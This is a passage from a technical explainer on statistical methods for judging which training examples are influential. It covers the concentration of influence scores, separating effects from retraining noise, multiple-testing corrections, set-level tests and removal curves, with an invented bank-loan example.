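sum of the k largest scores ≥ q × sum of all scores.

This rule works for Cook's distance, which is never negative. Influence scores sum to zero over the training set, so the rule has to use only the positive scores or take absolute values. It also assumes that examples with a large share of the total score account for a large share of the effect.

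In the malware study, 0.1 per cent of the files accounted for 6.3 per cent of the total influence. Wojnowicz and colleagues took this as a sign that inspecting a few files would be disproportionately useful. But some concentration occurs even when no observation is unusual. In a large regression with one normally distributed input and normally distributed errors, the top 0.1 per cent of Cook's distances account for about 4.5 per cent of the total. The malware model had 98,450 features, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a skewed distribution alone is weak evidence that the top examples are special. The concentrated scores in large language models also need to be compared with the concentration expected when no example is unusual.

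Wojnowicz and colleagues also removed the top files and retrained, which is stronger evidence. The table shows how far the coefficients moved, as the sum of the absolute changes, in a logistic regression with a penalty that favours zero coefficients:

| Files removed | Random files | Most influential files |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 4,486 | 4,646 |
| 23,000 | 4,979 | 30,504 |
| 230,000 | 17,049 | 79,026 |

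Removing the 23 most influential files moved the coefficients only 4 per cent further than removing 23 random ones. Since 23 random files out of 2.3 million should hardly matter, most of the movement in both cases probably came from the fitting procedure. But removing the top 1 per cent had about six times the effect of removing a random 1 per cent. The researchers did not test the top 0.1 per cent, which held 6.3 per cent of the influence.

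Removing the top 230,000 files lowered test accuracy from 99.47 to 90.24 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 99.45. Part of this drop may be misleading, because the same automatic system labelled both the training and test data. A model that no longer reproduces the system's mistakes loses accuracy on a test set that contains them.

### Separation from retraining noise

For a neural network, one can ask whether an example's effect stands out from retraining noise. Train R networks with the example and R without it, and let s be the standard deviation between runs on the same data. Then compute

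t = (difference between the two means) / (s √(2/R)),

and count the example as influential if t exceeds a chosen value, such as 2, in either direction.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh applied a test of this kind to every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. They trained ten networks with each training image and ten without it, and used five late checkpoints from each. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the example has no effect. With random initialisation, the average p-value for the leave-one-out effects was 0.331 for 150 images of three digits and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. When every network started from the same parameters and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

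A few pairs had consistent effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs. Like K and Søgaard, they found that a score can be stable without being accurate. The cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, even though the effects it was supposed to estimate were mostly noise.

Their p-values are more useful as a relative measure of noise than as exact error rates. The published formula compares each of the 50 checkpoints trained with the example to each of the 50 trained without it, and treats all 2,500 pairs as independent. This makes the standard error about seven times too small, even before accounting for the similarity of checkpoints from the same run. Yet the average p-value of 0.692 is too high for a well-calibrated test, which would average 0.5 if no example had any effect.

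The number of training runs needed varies greatly between models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* divides the variance from retraining by the variance from training on different random halves of the data. For a typical query, this ratio was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. To reduce it to 0.1, one must average 35 runs per subset for ResNet-9, but only two for BERT and four for GPT-2. Smaller removals need more runs. If effects add up, removing a random 1 per cent of the data produces about a twenty-fifth as much variance as removing a random half, so ResNet-9 would need roughly 870 runs per subset.

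Even a reliable effect may be too small to matter. With enough runs, a change of 0.0001 in a probability becomes statistically significant.

### A million tests

Testing every training example separately also produces many false positives. At a 5 per cent significance level, a million examples with no effect yield about 50,000 of them. If 100 of the million do have real effects and the test detects 80, the list of significant examples contains those 80 and about 49,995 false positives.

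The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each p-value would have to be below 0.00000005. That raises the required t from about 2 to about 5.5, so detecting a given effect takes roughly eight times as many runs. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected examples. Someone who only wants a list of candidates to inspect might accept a rate of 10 per cent.

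Both corrections still require retraining without each example. Using the scores to choose one group and then testing that group as a whole takes far less computation. If the test uses new training runs, chance patterns in the runs that produced the ranking can't make the group look influential.

### Statistical tests for influence estimates

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) define influence itself as the result of a test. Their measure, μ, describes how easily someone could tell from a trained model's output whether a set of examples was in its training data. It is the distance between the means of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate detects the set's absence 26 per cent of the time if μ = 1 and 91 per cent of the time if μ = 3.

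As with distributional influence, the aim is to capture differences that a comparison of means would miss. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect. The average gain is the same, but the first removal is better for someone who trains once, and the second is better for someone who trains many times and keeps the best model.

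Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retraining runs, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from gradients collected during a single run. They added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to the data they used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20 per cent of their ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the planted examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS. Their method still only ranks the examples. It also tries many thresholds and keeps the largest estimate of μ, so an example with no effect will rarely get exactly zero. They don't say how large an estimate chance alone could produce.

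For linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, do provide a test for a whole set. They argue that the cutoff 2/√n suits an observation picked at random but not one picked because its influence is the largest, since the largest of many values is always extreme. Their test therefore compares the set with the largest influence one would expect in ordinary data. They put the set aside, split the remaining data into blocks, and find the most influential set in each block. They then fit a distribution to these maxima and adjust it for the size of the full dataset. Unless the data have heavy tails and the set is small, this is a Gumbel distribution, and an observed influence δ has the p-value

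p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)),

where a is the distribution's location and b its spread.

One of their examples is a study that found rugged terrain had benefited African economies. Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho changed the relevant coefficient by 0.046. With a = 0.036 and b = 0.007, the formula gives a p-value of about 0.21, so this much influence is unremarkable. The Seychelles alone had excessive influence, with a p-value below 0.001.

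A set can therefore change a conclusion without being unusual, which is consistent with Broderick and colleagues' findings. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 reversed the sign of a coefficient and made it significant, but the influence of those 77 was within the expected range. A set of 17 had excessive influence (p = 0.019), although removing it did not reverse the sign. Konrad and Kuschnig's test helps to decide whether to investigate a set as a possible error or special case. It doesn't show how many observations a result depends on, and trying several set sizes requires correcting for multiple testing. The test also assumes that inputs and residuals are independent, and it has no equivalent yet for neural networks.

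Mehrabi and Rossi (2023), in *A Model-free Closeness-of-influence Test for Features in Supervised Learning*, ask the narrower question of whether two training examples differ in influence. Their test uses many models trained on random subsets. For half of the models, it swaps the two examples in the record of which data the model saw. It then calculates a score from each model's record and output, and compares the scores of swapped and unswapped models. If the two examples are interchangeable, either score is equally likely to be larger. With 1,000 models and a 5 per cent significance level, the test finds a difference if one group has the larger score in at least 56.1 per cent of the comparisons. The test could show whether the examples ranked 10th and 11th differ in influence, but not whether either is influential.

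### A change large enough to alter a decision

The cutoff k can be set to the size of a flipping set, the smallest number of top-ranked examples whose removal would flip the decision. Their removal must change the result by at least m, the distance to the decision threshold. Finding k therefore requires retraining or an accurate estimate of the effect of removing the whole group.

Predictions closer to the threshold usually need fewer removals, but this doesn't mean they depend on less of the training data. It is better to compare queries using the same m.

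### Removing the top k and retraining

A removal curve shows the actual change in the chosen quantity as more of the top-ranked examples are removed. It can combine a meaningful size of change with a check against retraining noise:

1. Choose the quantity and the smallest change that matters before looking at the scores.
2. Compute scores from several networks with different random seeds, and average them.
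3. Repeat the calculation with less and more damping, and count how many examples the top-k lists have in common.
4. Choose a few increasing values of k. For each one, remove the top k examples and retrain with several new seeds.
5. Remove random sets of the same sizes and retrain equally often.
6. For each k, subtract the average change after random removal from the average change after removing the top k, and compute a confidence interval for the difference.
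7. Report the largest k that is clearly too small and the smallest k that is clearly enough.

In this invented example, a bank trains a network on 50,000 past loan applications. Averaged over training runs, the network gives a new applicant log-odds of repayment of 1.2. The bank approves loans above 0.7, so the smallest change that matters is a drop of 0.5. The bank ranks the training examples by influence with a tenth of the usual damping, the usual damping and ten times the usual damping, averaging each ranking over five networks. The three rankings share 46 of their top 50 examples and 171 of their top 200, which is close enough to continue with one ranking. If they differed more, the bank would need a removal curve for each.

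The bank retrains 20 times for each top-k removal and 20 times for random removals of the same size, using a new random set each time. The standard deviation between runs is 0.20, so the standard error of each difference between the two means is 0.20 × √(2/20), or 0.063. With five values of k, 99 per cent intervals give at least 95 per cent confidence that all five contain the true difference.

| k | Additive estimate of the drop | Drop without the top k | Drop without k random examples | Difference | 99% interval |
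|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.37 to 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 0.96 to 1.28 |

The effect of the top 10 examples is within the noise. The top 50 have a real effect, but it is too small to matter here. The top 200 are clearly enough, and the top 100 may or may not be. The bank can therefore report that the required number is between 51 and 200, provided the effect rises steadily between the tested sizes. More runs at 100 and 150 would narrow the range. The additive estimate would have put the number above 200.

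Even so, some of the top 200 may contribute nothing, and a smaller set chosen in another way might have the same effect. With an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.20, about 3 per cent of networks trained without the 200 would still approve the loan.

The share of repaid loans among the random examples also matters. If most of the top 200 are loans that were repaid, removing them makes repayment rarer in the training data, which lowers the prediction for everyone. A second comparison could remove 200 random repaid loans. If that lowered the log-odds by 0.60, most of the apparent influence would come from the change in class balance.

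The example takes 200 retraining runs, or about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Published removal experiments often use far fewer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues took five images generated by a diffusion model, removed a fixed percentage of the most influential training examples for each, and retrained. They estimated each loss with 5,000 random samples. Using that many samples reduces the error in measuring one model's loss, but only more training runs can average out the differences between runs.

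### Models that cannot be retrained

For a large language model, researchers can usually complete only the first three steps, using saved checkpoints instead of separately trained networks. Suppose they compute nine rankings by combining three late checkpoints with three damping levels, and 30 examples appear in the top 100 of all nine. They can report that these 30 have consistently high estimated influence on this model, but not that 30 examples are influential, because the cutoff of 100 was arbitrary and nobody has measured the effect of removing them. Checkpoints from one run are also weak evidence of what a new run would learn.

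Scoring the same training examples for unrelated queries shows which ones rank high for every query. These examples may just have large gradients, and leaving them out makes the list more specific to the query under study.

The researchers can also run the whole procedure on a smaller model trained on similar data, or on the fine-tuning stage alone. The range they measure for k would then apply only to the smaller model or to the fine-tuning data. Alternatively, they can continue training the existing model briefly with less weight on the selected examples. This tests a change close to the current parameters, not what the model would have learned without the examples.

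*Influential Instances* suggests a way to use the ranking without a cutoff. It fits a small decision tree that predicts each example's influence from its features. In a penguin dataset, the tree showed that birds with deep bills had the most influence on a model that predicted sex. For text, the features could be a document's source, length or topic. The researchers could then say that documents of a certain kind tend to have higher scores, without deciding how many of those documents are influential.
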